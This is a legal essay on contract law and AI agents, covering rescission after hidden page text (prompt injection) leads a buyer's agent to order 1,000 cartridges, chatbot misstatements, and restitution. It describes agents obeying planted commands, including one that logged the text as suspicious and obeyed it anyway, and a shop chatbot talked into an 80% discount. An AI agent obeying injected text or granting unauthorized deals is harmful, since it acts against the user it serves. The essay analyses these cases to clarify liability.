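In versions 4 and 5 of the cartridge order, hidden text on the seller's page made the agent change 100 to 1,000. The seller planted the text in version 4, but a stranger planted it in version 5 without the seller's knowledge. American law lets a buyer rescind if the seller misled her into the deal. If an outsider misled her, she can't rescind once an innocent seller has acted on the order.

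### When the seller planted the text

Under section 159 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a misrepresentation is an assertion that does not match the facts. Section 164 lets a buyer avoid the contract if the seller's fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced her to agree and she was justified in relying on it. A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the seller knew it was false and meant it to bring about the deal, and material if it would probably lead a reasonable person to agree. The buyer can therefore avoid the contract over an honest mistake about an important fact or a lie about a minor one.

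Misrepresentation overlaps with mistake, because anyone who believes a false statement is mistaken. Hoffer (2024) argues in *Misrepresentation* that the test and the remedy should be the same for both unless the misrepresentation was fraudulent. The trader in version 4 could probably rely on either, since the seller caused her mistake. Misrepresentation is more useful when the manipulation is small. If hidden text made her agent pay $52 a cartridge instead of $50, a court might think the effect too minor for the law of mistake, but a deliberate deception could still be enough for misrepresentation.

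However, hidden text does not always assert anything. Text saying that the cartridges come only in lots of 1,000 is a false statement of fact, but text telling the agent to order 1,000 is a command, which cannot be true or false. The trader could argue that the command worked by passing for one of her own instructions, so the seller was in effect asserting that she wanted 1,000. She could also use section 160, which treats hiding a fact from someone as asserting that it does not exist. By making the text invisible to human visitors, the seller kept her from learning that the page would alter her order.

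Her best argument probably rests on section 161, under which silence can count as an assertion if the seller knows that disclosure would correct the buyer's mistake about a basic assumption, and if staying silent falls short of good faith and fair dealing. The seller planted the text so that buyers would get a quantity they had not chosen, then took their orders without telling them. This argument does not depend on whether the text was a lie or a command.

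The trader could even claim that there is no contract. Martin notes in *Fraud and Misrepresentation* that most misrepresentations make a contract voidable. But under section 163, quoted in LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation*, there is no contract if a person appears to agree because of a misrepresentation about the essential terms and "neither knows nor has reasonable opportunity to know" them. The quantity is an essential term, and the trader never saw it. The seller would reply that her agent saw it, and that she could have used an agent that showed her its orders first.

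The difference matters little when she is only claiming money from a dishonest seller. It would matter more if someone had used hidden text to trick an agent into selling its user's laptop and the buyer had already resold it.

### Can a machine be deceived?

The trader must also show that the misrepresentation induced her to agree, although only her agent read it. English courts have considered whether a lie to a machine counts, in cases where the victim's decisions were automated or mechanical.

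In *Davies v Flackett* (1973), an English criminal case, the court took the view that nobody can deceive a machine, because it has no mind. *The Fraud Act 2006*, an article about the statute of that name, mentions the same problem with ticket machines at railway stations. Under section 2(5) of the Act, which Monaghan (2022) discusses in *Criminal Law Directions*, a person can now make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to respond to communications, even if no human is involved.

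The Act concerns crimes, but the High Court reached a similar result in a civil case, *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007). Renault UK gave members of a pilots' association a discount on new cars. Fleetpro placed 217 orders under the scheme, only three of them for eligible buyers. According to Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, a Renault executive printed Fleetpro's e-mails and an assistant entered the orders into the company's computer. The judge, Richard Seymour, saw no objection to treating a machine as the recipient of a fraudulent misrepresentation, provided that it acts for the claimant and is set up to handle the false information differently from the truth.

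Renault still lost, because it had made a profit on every car and could not prove any loss. That would be less of a problem for the trader, because a buyer who only wants to rescind, unlike one claiming damages, does not generally have to prove a loss.

Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, had a different problem in *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025). Between 2012 and 2015 it paid out just under 12.1 billion kroner, or about £1.4 billion, on 4,170 invalid claims for refunds of dividend tax. One clerk processed well over 90% of all dividend tax refund claims, handling 70 to 80 a day by 2015. He checked that the paperwork was there and that the figures were consistent. The judge, Andrew Baker, found that the clerk had not relied on the documents, because thinking about what they meant was not part of his job.

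SKAT also argued that its system as a whole had relied on the documents. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) explains that, under this idea of "systemic reliance", a system can rely on information no human has considered if its designers built it on the basis that whoever supplied the information was telling the truth. But SKAT produced no evidence of what the system's designers had intended, and Baker would not infer their intention from the forms. He described SKAT's controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and concluded that the claimants had exploited them without misleading SKAT in the way it alleged.

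According to the Commercial Court's summary of the case, SKAT's claims for unjust enrichment also failed, because they depended on the same alleged misstatements. Baker found that the documents did not contain most of those alleged misstatements, so his views on reliance were not the only reason SKAT lost. The Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

### Relying on a page through an agent

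The seller in version 4 could use Baker's reasoning to argue that it merely exploited a badly protected agent. But SKAT's clerk would have approved the claims whatever he believed about them, whereas the trader's agent would presumably have ordered 100 without the hidden text. The trader could test this by giving the agent the same request many times, with and without the text. If it ordered 1,000 in all 50 trials with the text and in none without it, the seller would struggle to deny that the text caused the larger order.

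A test like this may be the best evidence she can get. Dechert warns that businesses will find it hard to prove reliance if they cannot explain how their AI systems work, and a sole trader knows much less about her agent's design than the company that built it.

Seymour's test in *Renault* works well if the seller lied to the agent about the lot size, because the agent would have acted differently if told the truth. It works less well if the seller simply gave the agent a command, because a command has no true version to compare it with. It would be perverse if the seller did better by commanding the agent than by lying to it. A court could avoid this by focusing on what the seller concealed from the trader.

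The seller's claim to $50,000 depends on treating the agent as the trader's tool, so that whatever it sends is her message. To be consistent, whatever the seller tells the agent should also count as told to her. She relied on the page being honest when she sent her agent to shop there, just as she would have if an assistant had read it to her over the phone. A court might hesitate because reliance normally involves a belief, and she had no belief about this particular page. But the seller can hardly raise that objection, because nobody was thinking about the order it wants to enforce either.

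The trader's failure to use a better-protected agent should not help the seller either. Under section 172 of the Restatement, a victim's carelessness does not usually make her reliance unjustified, and according to the Commercial Court's summary, a fraudster cannot defend himself by arguing that the victim should have spotted the fraud. In *Renault*, Seymour also endorsed a 1914 ruling that it is no defense to deceit that the victim's own representative knew the truth. By analogy, it should be no defense for the seller that the trader's agent noted in its log that the text looked suspicious and then obeyed it.

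These rules also protect shops that sell through AI agents. If a customer gets a free PlayStation by showing the shop's agent a forged letter from the owner, the shop can rescind. If he gets it through clever argument without saying anything false, he has made no misrepresentation, and the shop needs another ground for rescission.

### When a stranger planted the text

Under section 164(2) of the Restatement, a buyer can avoid a contract because of a misrepresentation by someone who is not a party to it, unless the seller gave value or relied materially on the deal, in good faith and without reason to know of the misrepresentation. In version 5, the seller thought the order was genuine and gave value by shipping 1,000 cartridges, so the trader cannot rescind on this ground.

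Her agreement to buy is no more real in version 5 than it was in version 4. But the loss from rescission would now fall on a seller who has done nothing wrong and may have spent money on the sale, rather than on the person who dishonestly arranged to gain from it.

The seller keeps this protection only while it is innocent. Page's *Sec 338 Advantage Taken Of False Statement By Other Who Is Not Agent* says that a victim can have a transaction set aside if the other party knows about an outsider's fraud and takes advantage of it. If the seller finds the planted review, sees that orders have jumped and leaves the review up, later buyers can treat the seller much like the one in version 4.

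Under the older rule in *Sec 1518 Misrepresentations By Third Persons*, part of Samuel Williston's treatise on contracts, the buyer can also rescind if the seller gave no value before learning of the misrepresentation. The trader should therefore report the hidden text before the cartridges leave the warehouse. The seller might answer that its promise to deliver them was already value, and American law is inconsistent on whether a promise is enough.

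This problem mostly doesn't arise under the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of rules that parties to international contracts can adopt. Under Article 3.2.8, which appears in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, a victim of an outsider's fraud can avoid the contract if the other party has not yet reasonably acted in reliance on it. If the seller has made a promise but done nothing to carry it out, the victim could probably still avoid the contract.

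The stranger's identity may also matter, since few people would gain by making somebody else's customers buy too many cartridges. A prankster might do it, or a competitor who hopes to overwhelm the seller with returns. A marketer who earns a commission on each sale has a better motive, and the law may not regard him as an outsider. The Supreme Court of California once quoted a rule from the first Restatement of Agency that lets a buyer rescind because of untrue statements by a representative whom the seller entrusted with negotiations, even if the buyer knew the representative had no authority to make them. A marketer who only posts links is probably not negotiating for the seller, but one who answers customers' questions might be.

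The result in version 5 may still seem unfair to the trader, because she cannot see the hidden text, while the seller runs the page and can search for it. The best response within the present rule is to expand what sellers have reason to know. Knowing that prompt injection exists is probably not enough, because section 164(2) refers to the particular misrepresentation. But if cheap tools can find hidden text in customer reviews, a court could reasonably expect a large store to use them, and treat it as having reason to know what they would have found.

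Until then, the trader can sue the stranger for deceit if she can find him, or rely on the law of mistake. Section 164(2) does not remove that option, but if the seller had no reason to suspect anything, she would face the same difficulty as in version 3.

### Steering an agent without lying

Sellers can also influence agents by ordinary means, without hidden text or false statements. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested this in ABxLab, a simulated shopping environment, by varying prices, ratings, the order of products and short persuasive messages. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers influence AI shoppers, describes the resulting shifts in the agents' choices as large and predictable. It also found that agents tend to prefer options they see early, and it cites a bargaining simulation in which sellers' agents got higher prices when instructed to anchor,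 which means setting a reference figure that pulls the negotiation toward it.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store with eight real Amazon listings in each product category and had AI agents choose among them. They randomly varied the products' features and the platform's labels, then let a seller rewrite its product description to appeal to the agents. Minor changes in wording could substantially increase the seller's share of purchases. However, the agents saw only a page of search results. A real store would give them more information to check and the seller more opportunities to persuade them.

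These experiments mostly measure whether an agent's choice changed, which doesn't show that the new choice was worse. There is some evidence of bad deals. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which negotiating agents overspent and made unreasonable transactions. It also notes that most research gives agents explicit limits, such as a budget, and checks whether they obey. Less is known about agents with vague instructions, even though sellers have the most room to steer them.

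None of this is misrepresentation. A buyer may be able to rescind if the seller falsely claims that only two printers are left, whether she or her agent read the claim. But the seller does nothing wrong by mentioning a real shortage, even if it knows that agents respond to scarcity more strongly than people do.

### Undue influence and unconscionability

Even if no one said anything false, a contract can be voidable for undue influence, which is unfair persuasion by someone in a position of dominance or trust over the person persuaded. A seller doesn't normally have such a position over a stranger's agent, but the agent's provider might have one over the user, who trusts it to shop in her interests. Suppose a printer manufacturer secretly pays a provider to favor its printers. Section 177 of the Restatement protects a seller who knew nothing about an outsider's undue influence, but a manufacturer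 that paid for the influence can't claim that protection. The user would still have to convince a court that the provider persuaded her, even though it actually made the choice for her.

Unconscionability may be more promising. Cheong and Zou compare how courts in different countries apply it. In Australia, since *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), a party can escape a deal if a special disadvantage seriously affected her ability to judge her own interests and the other side knowingly exploited it. English courts look for a serious disadvantage, morally culpable exploitation and a transaction that is "overreaching and oppressive".

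Version 4 fits the Australian test fairly well. A user whose agent obeys any text it reads cannot look after her own interests while the agent is shopping, and the seller planted the text to exploit this. The English test is harder to meet because $50 is a fair price, though a court might find it oppressive to make a sole trader buy ten times what she needs.

Proving exploitation is harder when the seller's agent is also a language model. The agent might learn through trial and error, without anyone at the company knowing, that certain phrases make other agents overspend. Cheong and Zou favor the Australian "system of conduct" rule, which focuses less on what one person knew about another and doesn't require anyone to identify a particular victim. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia applied the rule to a college that had removed safeguards against enrolling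 unsuitable or unwilling students. By analogy, a store might break the law if it removed its confirmation step because it knew agents would then order too much.

In the United States, the trader could rely on section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The process in version 4 was about as unfair as possible, which could outweigh the reasonable unit price. The section could also give her a better result than rescission, because a court can limit an unconscionable term instead of refusing to enforce the whole contract. It could in principle reduce the quantity to 100, so that she gets the cartridges she wanted and owes only $5,000. Courts are less willing to help businesses than consumers under this section, but a sole trader tricked by hidden text is a sympathetic case.

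It is less clear that unconscionability could help her in version 5. Some Australian judges have suggested that keeping a benefit can be unconscionable even if the recipient obtained it innocently. In *Quoine*, Mance similarly thought it unconscionable for a trader to keep gains if he recognized that they came from a major error as soon as he learned of them. On that view, a seller who discovered the planted review after shipping might have to take the cartridges back. Rick Bigwood and Pauline Ridge, whom Cheong and Zou cite, disagree. They argue that the doctrine protects people whose consent was impaired when they made the contract, and that the exploitation must happen then.

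Laws against unfair business practices offer another legal option, mostly for consumers. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Only the government can enforce it, but many states have similar laws under which buyers can sue. It may be hard to show that text no human can see would deceive a reasonable consumer. Unfairness is a better fit, because under the federal test a practice can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A seller could reply that people can avoid hidden text by shopping for themselves, but that argument is weak if the seller's store invites agents to buy from it.

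## Can a false statement by an agent be taken back?

Suppose the sole trader cannot get out of the cartridge order and has 900 cartridges she doesn't need. She tells her AI agent to sell them online, and her own agent may now mislead somebody else. Whether she can take back a false statement it makes depends on the kind of statement and on what the reader has done since reading it.

The agent might offer a school all 900 cartridges at $3 each, although she told the agent to ask for $30. The offer binds her only once the school accepts it, so she can usually revoke it before then.

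A trader's AI agent might quote a school the right price for printer cartridges but wrongly say that they fit the school's printers. The misrepresentation then comes from the trader's side. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, notes that English law covers false statements by a party's representative as well as by the party. The trader can correct the statement before the school buys, but after that the school decides whether to rescind.

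If the school instead only asks her which brand fits its printers, then spends $4,000 elsewhere on the wrong one, it has no contract with her to set aside. It could at most claim damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. It would have to show that she owed it a duty of care, which is harder when she had nothing to gain from the advice.

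### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare, and the airline refused a partial refund.

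Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean, in his own words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website, so Air Canada was responsible for what it told customers.

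Rivers then found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had relied on the answer, reasonably, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another is wrong. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the estimated bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt seems to have lost C$10 to an arithmetic slip.)

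Rescission would have been little use to Moffatt, who had already taken the flights and could not give them back. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put the victim where they would have been without the false statement. The award fits that aim if a truthful answer would have led Moffatt to ask for the reduced fare before flying.

The decision has received more attention than its legal weight justifies. In an e-mail to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, so nobody knows whether a well-drafted term would have protected it.

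### Few later decisions

Courts have decided little since then about businesses whose chatbots mislead customers. In June 2026, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision. England has no authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group. The taskforce thinks a business may be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that these claims may be impractical to litigate, which is plausible given that the leading case was worth C$650.

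The closest later decision is a May 2026 judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, published by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW. It concerns a beauty clinic run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the clinic's chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, although neither had completed any specialist training.

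The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that its source material contained no such claim. The court still treated the answers as the clinic's own commercial acts. It said the clinic had shown how much control it had over the chatbot when, after a complaint, it easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. The court did not decide whether a user who provokes a false answer with a loaded question should be treated differently, and it allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

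In 2026, another German court, in Munich, held Google directly liable for AI summaries that wrongly linked two publishers to subscription traps and fraud. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that an ordinary search engine is liable in Germany only after someone has notified it of an obvious infringement. The Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google said it would appeal.

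These rulings stop a business from repeating a falsehood, but neither set aside a contract or compensated a customer who had relied on what the AI system wrote. A pending American suit may address bad advice more directly. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* reports that the plaintiff alleges negligent and intentional misrepresentation, and also wants to hold OpenAI to a contract that ChatGPT "attempted to sign".

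Regulators and legislators have mostly ruled out the excuse that Air Canada tried. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. California's AB 316, which DLA Piper also discusses, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system autonomously caused the harm, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

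### Who can rescind

If the trader's agent falsely told the school that the cartridges fit its printers, only the school can rescind for misrepresentation, even if the trader didn't know about the statement and would have objected to it. If the trader could rescind as well, she could wait to see whether cartridge prices rose and, if they did, use her own agent's false statement to get out of the sale. To rescind, she needs another ground, such as her own mistake about the price.

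The school can also keep the cartridges if it finds a use for them. It may then claim damages, and in England the trader would find that claim hard to resist. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party who induced a contract by a false statement is liable unless she proves that she believed it, on reasonable grounds, until the contract was made. A seller whose agent invented the statement will struggle to prove this, because nobody on her side had even thought about the statement, let alone believed it. A court could ask instead whether she had good reason to trust the agent, but the Act requires an actual belief in the statement.

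### Revoking an offer

An offer is easier to take back, but the trader has to tell the school before it accepts. In American and English law, a revocation generally takes effect when it reaches the other side, so deleting the offer from her own records does not revoke it. If the school also uses an agent, it may accept within seconds.

Some offers cannot be revoked even then. Under section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant who promises in a signed record to keep an offer for goods open cannot withdraw it during that time, for up to three months. An agent that adds "this price is good for 30 days" to a quote to be helpful might leave its user unable to revoke the offer. In Germany, offers are ordinarily binding unless the person making them has ruled this out.

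In 2026 a chatbot called Quinn offered a customer of BMW Toronto C$27,162.79 for his 2021 BMW X3 and booked an appointment to complete the deal. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026), the chatbot had confused the balance of the customer's car loan with the purchase price, and the offer was reportedly about C$7,000 more than the car was worth. An employee called to withdraw the offer. The dealership was probably entitled to do that if the customer had not yet accepted, but the call came too late if agreeing to the appointment counted as acceptance.

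Choice Home Warranty was in a worse position because its chatbot accepted an offer instead of making one. Acceptance normally completes a contract, and there is no general right to revoke it. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports that Robert Brown, a customer with a failing air conditioner, proposed a $3,000 payout in place of a new unit. The chatbot replied that the company would "proceed with the payout option". The company later refused to pay, and an employee told Brown that the AI had been running for about a week and was "miscommunicating to people".

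A malfunction is a weak excuse under American agency law as well. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) retells an illustration from the Restatement in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop, and the shopkeeper bills the owner. When the dog starts fetching beer without being sent, the owner still has to pay for it.

Both companies honored the deals after journalists contacted them, so no court had to decide either case.

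### Deals too good to believe

A business can also argue that the other side must have known the agent was wrong. If the trader's agent offers all 900 cartridges for $1 in total, no reasonable school would think she meant it, and accepting quickly shouldn't help the school. If the agent offers them at $20 each when she wanted $30, the offer looks like an ordinary clearance sale, and she would probably be bound. At $3 each, the school might suspect a missing zero, especially if it had just seen the same cartridges elsewhere for $50.

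A harder example comes from a British shop owner's Reddit post. The shop's chatbot was meant to help customers navigate the website and to take orders. dev.ua reports that one customer talked it into a 25% discount, then 80%, and ordered about £8,000 worth of goods. The owner cancelled the order, and the customer threatened to sue. Hinojosa adds in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the chatbot, which then generated a coupon code.

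The customer can argue that haggling is legal, that the shop chose to have a chatbot deal with its customers, and that a code that works at the checkout looks official. But he had spent an hour watching the discount grow for no commercial reason, which should have made him doubt that the owner had approved it. A court would probably side with the shop if the discount was 80%, but might well side with the customer if it was 25%. A shopper who received the 80% code without haggling would have a better case. The shop may not need to argue that the customer should have had doubts if its terms treat an order as an offer it can refuse.

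The same reasoning can defeat a claim based on a chatbot's promise. In a Chinese case, a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. The chatbot insisted it was right, promised RMB 100,000 in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for RMB 9,999 and lost in December 2025.

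CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports the court's view that the promise did not express the provider's will and that Liang could not reasonably rely on it. The facts make this view easier to reconcile with *Moffatt*. Air Canada used its chatbot to tell customers about its own fares, while Liang's provider had built a tool for discussing almost anything and had not set it up to settle claims.

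### Disclaimers

A warning that answers may be wrong can make it less reasonable to rely on them. The provider in Liang's case had put conspicuous warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and the court counted them in the provider's favor. According to the law firm Benesch, explicit warnings to users also helped persuade the court in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia defamation case, that ChatGPT's output was not defamatory.

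General knowledge that AI makes mistakes is a weaker defense. The Hamm clinic argued that consumers know they must check a chatbot's answers. The court found no evidence of this and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted them. Google likewise argued that users could check its sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the Munich judges rejected this argument and found that nothing had alerted readers to any unreliability. The judges did not have to decide what effect a prominent warning would have had.

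A business gets more protection from a notice that states the limits of the assistant's authority, such as "this assistant cannot agree prices, and no sale is final until a member of staff confirms it". A customer who has read that can hardly believe the assistant has closed a deal. But the notice won't help much if the business routinely ships whatever the assistant sells. It also doesn't protect the business against false statements of fact, which customers may rely on when they place an order that staff then confirm.

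### Corrections that come too late

A correction works only if it reaches the misled person before they act. Air Canada's correct policy was one click away from the false answer, but that was not enough. Three months after Moffatt's flights, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An update could help later passengers, but not Moffatt.

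Once the business knows about the error, keeping quiet makes things worse, because the Restatement's rule on silence also covers a failure to correct an earlier statement. The trader should search her agent's messages for everyone who received the false claim about the printers, and write to each of them. This is easier with software than with a salesman, who may not remember what he told people.

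If the school has already acted, estoppel may hold the trader to a promise as well as to a statement of fact. For example, an American court might make her honor a promise to hold the cartridges if the school turned down another supplier because of it. English courts generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defense, not as a basis for suing.

Confidential information is even harder to take back. Suppose the agent truthfully tells the school that the trader would accept $18 a cartridge. She can ask the school to disregard this, but it will not offer her $30 now. Rescinding a sale at $18 would return the goods and the money, but the school would still know her lowest price when they negotiated again.

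The law gives somewhat more protection to a trade secret, such as a supplier's unpublished formula that an agent attaches to the wrong e-mail. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a recipient can be liable for using a secret if, before materially changing her position, she had reason to know that it reached her by accident. A prompt message asking her to delete the file is therefore worth sending, and a court can order her not to use the formula. If the agent posted the formula on a public forum and competitors have copied it, it may no longer qualify as a trade secret.

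## If the contract is set aside, who gives back what?

Even if the sole trader has a ground for escaping the order for 1,000 cartridges, she and the seller still have to work out what each must give back. By then, she may have used some of the cartridges and the seller may have spent her money. The main American guide to these questions is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), which replaced a version from 1937.

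Under section 13, a person who handed over money or goods because of fraud or a material misrepresentation can rescind and recover them. Section 54 covers how the two sides then settle up, whether the ground is fraud, mistake or something else. Section 6 covers money that someone paid by mistake and did not owe, and the trader would rely on it if the order never counted as hers.

### The accounts for the cartridge order

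Under section 54, each side must return the price or goods it received and pay for any other benefits it got from the deal. A court can also make one side cover the other's related expenses if justice requires it.

Suppose the boxes went straight to a storage unit, and the trader's assistant used 150 cartridges before the trader found out how many had arrived. Cartridges now sell for $45 each. She can return the other 850 but must pay $6,750 for the 150 used. She therefore recovers $50,000 less $6,750, or $43,250, before return costs and any losses the seller can claim. Under UETA's error rule she would recover nothing, because using even one cartridge ends the statutory right.

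The deduction is based on what the used cartridges were worth, because rescission leaves no contract price to apply. The seller might argue that they were worth $50 each when the assistant used them, which would raise the deduction to $7,500. The seller has more at stake in the 850 unused cartridges, which come back in perfect condition but, at $45 each, are worth $4,250 less in total than when they left the warehouse.

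Section 54 generally allows rescission only if it returns the other side to its original position or fairly compensates it for any shortfall. An innocent seller could therefore ask for some or all of the $4,250, especially if the trader was slow to complain. It could also ask for its shipping costs. If delivery cost the seller $600 and returning the boxes costs another $700, a court might well make the trader pay both in version 3, where her agent added a zero for no apparent reason. That would leave her with $41,950, before any allowance for the fall in price.

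The seller in version 4 has a much weaker claim to any of this because it planted hidden text to make the buyer's agent order too many cartridges. Under section 54, a court can leave a loss with a party if that party's fault makes it fair to do so. The buyer would still have to return the 850 cartridges and would probably have to pay for those she used.

### Labels, repairs and computing time

The closest real case to the cartridge order began in 1968, when the vice-president of Reed's, a photo shop in Texas, filled out a form to buy price labels. A customer interrupted him, and when he went back to the form he wrote "4MM" for the last item. He wanted 4,000 labels, but in the label trade "MM" means a million. The seller, Monarch, printed four million labels to the shop's design and sent them by truck. Reed's refused the delivery and phoned Monarch immediately.

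In *Monarch Marking Sys. Co. v. Reed's Photo Mart, Inc.* (1972), Reed's meant to order 4,000 labels, which would have cost $2.68 at 67 cents per thousand, but ordered four million by mistake. The Texas Supreme Court made Reed's pay the full $2,680, plus $750 for Monarch's lawyers. The jury had not found that Monarch knew about the mistake, and a lower court wanted a new trial on whether it should have known. Justice Pope explained that the answer would make no difference, because Monarch had already done all the work and Reed's had made no effort to put it back where it started, even as far as circumstances allowed.

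The trader is better off than Reed's because other people buy printer cartridges. If the seller had printed her logo on all 1,000, she would have much the same problem. Section 54 is more flexible than the 1972 decision because it lets a buyer make up the seller's loss in money. But nobody else wanted labels designed for Reed's, so Reed's would still have had to pay most of the price as fair compensation, and would have saved little more than Monarch's profit.

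A buyer cannot return a service either, but a court can put a value on it. Erwin Cruz hired a company to dry out and clean his storm-damaged house in Dallas, under contracts that left out a warning required by Texas law. He later claimed all $1,059,940.52 that he, and others on his behalf, had paid, with no deduction for the work. In *Cruz v. Andrews Restoration, Inc.* (2012), Chief Justice Jefferson rejected the claim, partly because Cruz had not proved any loss. Jefferson added that "rescission is not a one-way street", so even if Cruz had proved a loss, the company's fault would not have entitled him to free repairs.

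The same court applied this idea to a house sale a year later. According to Justia's *Morton v. Nguyen* (2013), the buyers made payments for almost three years, then cancelled because the seller had not given them legally required information. The seller wanted credit for the rent the buyers would otherwise have paid. The court agreed that cancellation required both sides to make restitution.

Texas courts ordinarily expect a person who rescinds to return what she received, or offer to, before she sues. In *Cruz*, Jefferson dropped that requirement for claims under the state's consumer statute, as long as the court can subtract what the claimant owes. This follows section 54, under which the trader could claim $43,250 without first shipping 850 cartridges back to a seller who might refuse them.

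AI agents are likely to buy many things that nobody can return. Suppose the trader's agent pays $8,000 for 1,000 hours of cloud computing when she asked for 100, and uses 300 hours before she stops it. At $8 an hour, she should pay $2,400 for the time used and recover $5,600, provided the company can still rent out the other 700 hours.

She might object that 200 of the 300 hours were no use to her. If the company is innocent, it will probably get paid for them anyway, because it supplied the computing time and cannot use those hours again. If it tricked her agent into buying them, she has a good argument for paying only for the hours that benefited her.

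Information is harder to give back. If the agent buys a list of 5,000 potential customers, the trader can delete the file, but the agent may already have written to all of them. A court could make her pay what the information was worth. If the list is valuable mainly the first time someone uses it, that could be the full price, and she would gain nothing by rescinding.

### Paying a bill that nobody owed

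Suppose the trader owes a supplier $5,000 for a printer and her agent pays the bill twice. She can claim the extra $5,000 under section 6 and has nothing to return. It generally does not matter if she or her agent was careless. In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit cited New York decisions from the 1870s that let payers recover mistaken payments no matter how negligent they had been.

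English law also allows recovery, but with an exception that could matter for AI agents. According to Allen & Overy's *Can we have our money back please mister*, a payer cannot recover if he decided not to ask whether the facts behind the payment were correct. The supplier might argue that anyone who lets software pay bills unreviewed has made that decision. That argument seems unfair to a user who expected the agent to do the checking. It would be stronger against someone who had seen two identical invoices, wondered about them and told the agent to pay both.

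The trader also cannot use section 6 to get around a contract that is still valid. In *United States v. Systron-Donner Corporation*, a federal appeals court distinguished payments under a "supposed contract" from payments under contracts that the parties had actually negotiated. If the order for 1,000 cartridges binds her, she owed the $50,000 when her agent paid it. To recover the money, she must first meet the tests for rescinding the contract, even if she calls the payment a mistake.

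### Citibank's $894 million mistake

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, which did not have to repay it until September 2023. The bank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. To do this in the bank's software, staff had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal account by filling in three fields. They filled in only one. Three people approved the transaction. An on-screen warning that money would leave the bank didn't give the amount, and the employee who clicked "yes" expected the interest to leave.

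Citibank sent out the interest and about $894 million of its own money. It discovered the error the next morning and asked for the principal back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten firms that managed loans for others kept about $500 million. Revlon's loan was then trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the firms had received far more than they could have sold their loans for.

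A federal district court in New York ruled on February 16, 2021, that the firms could keep the money (Choate, 2022). It relied on a rule called "discharge for value", which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt by someone other than the debtor, if the creditor made no misrepresentation and had no notice of the mistake. The judge, Jesse Furman, thought the firms had reasonably believed that Revlon was repaying the loan, because the amounts matched what Revlon owed to the penny. According to Vinson & Elkins' *Second Circuit Determines Agents Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders Does Not Invoke Discharge for Value*, lenders and banks then started adding "erroneous payment" clauses to their agreements. Some people called these clauses "Revlon Blockers".

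The Second Circuit overturned the ruling on September 8, 2022. It found that the firms had notice, because four things should have made them suspicious:

- nobody had told them that a repayment was coming, although the loan agreement required it
- they believed Revlon was insolvent
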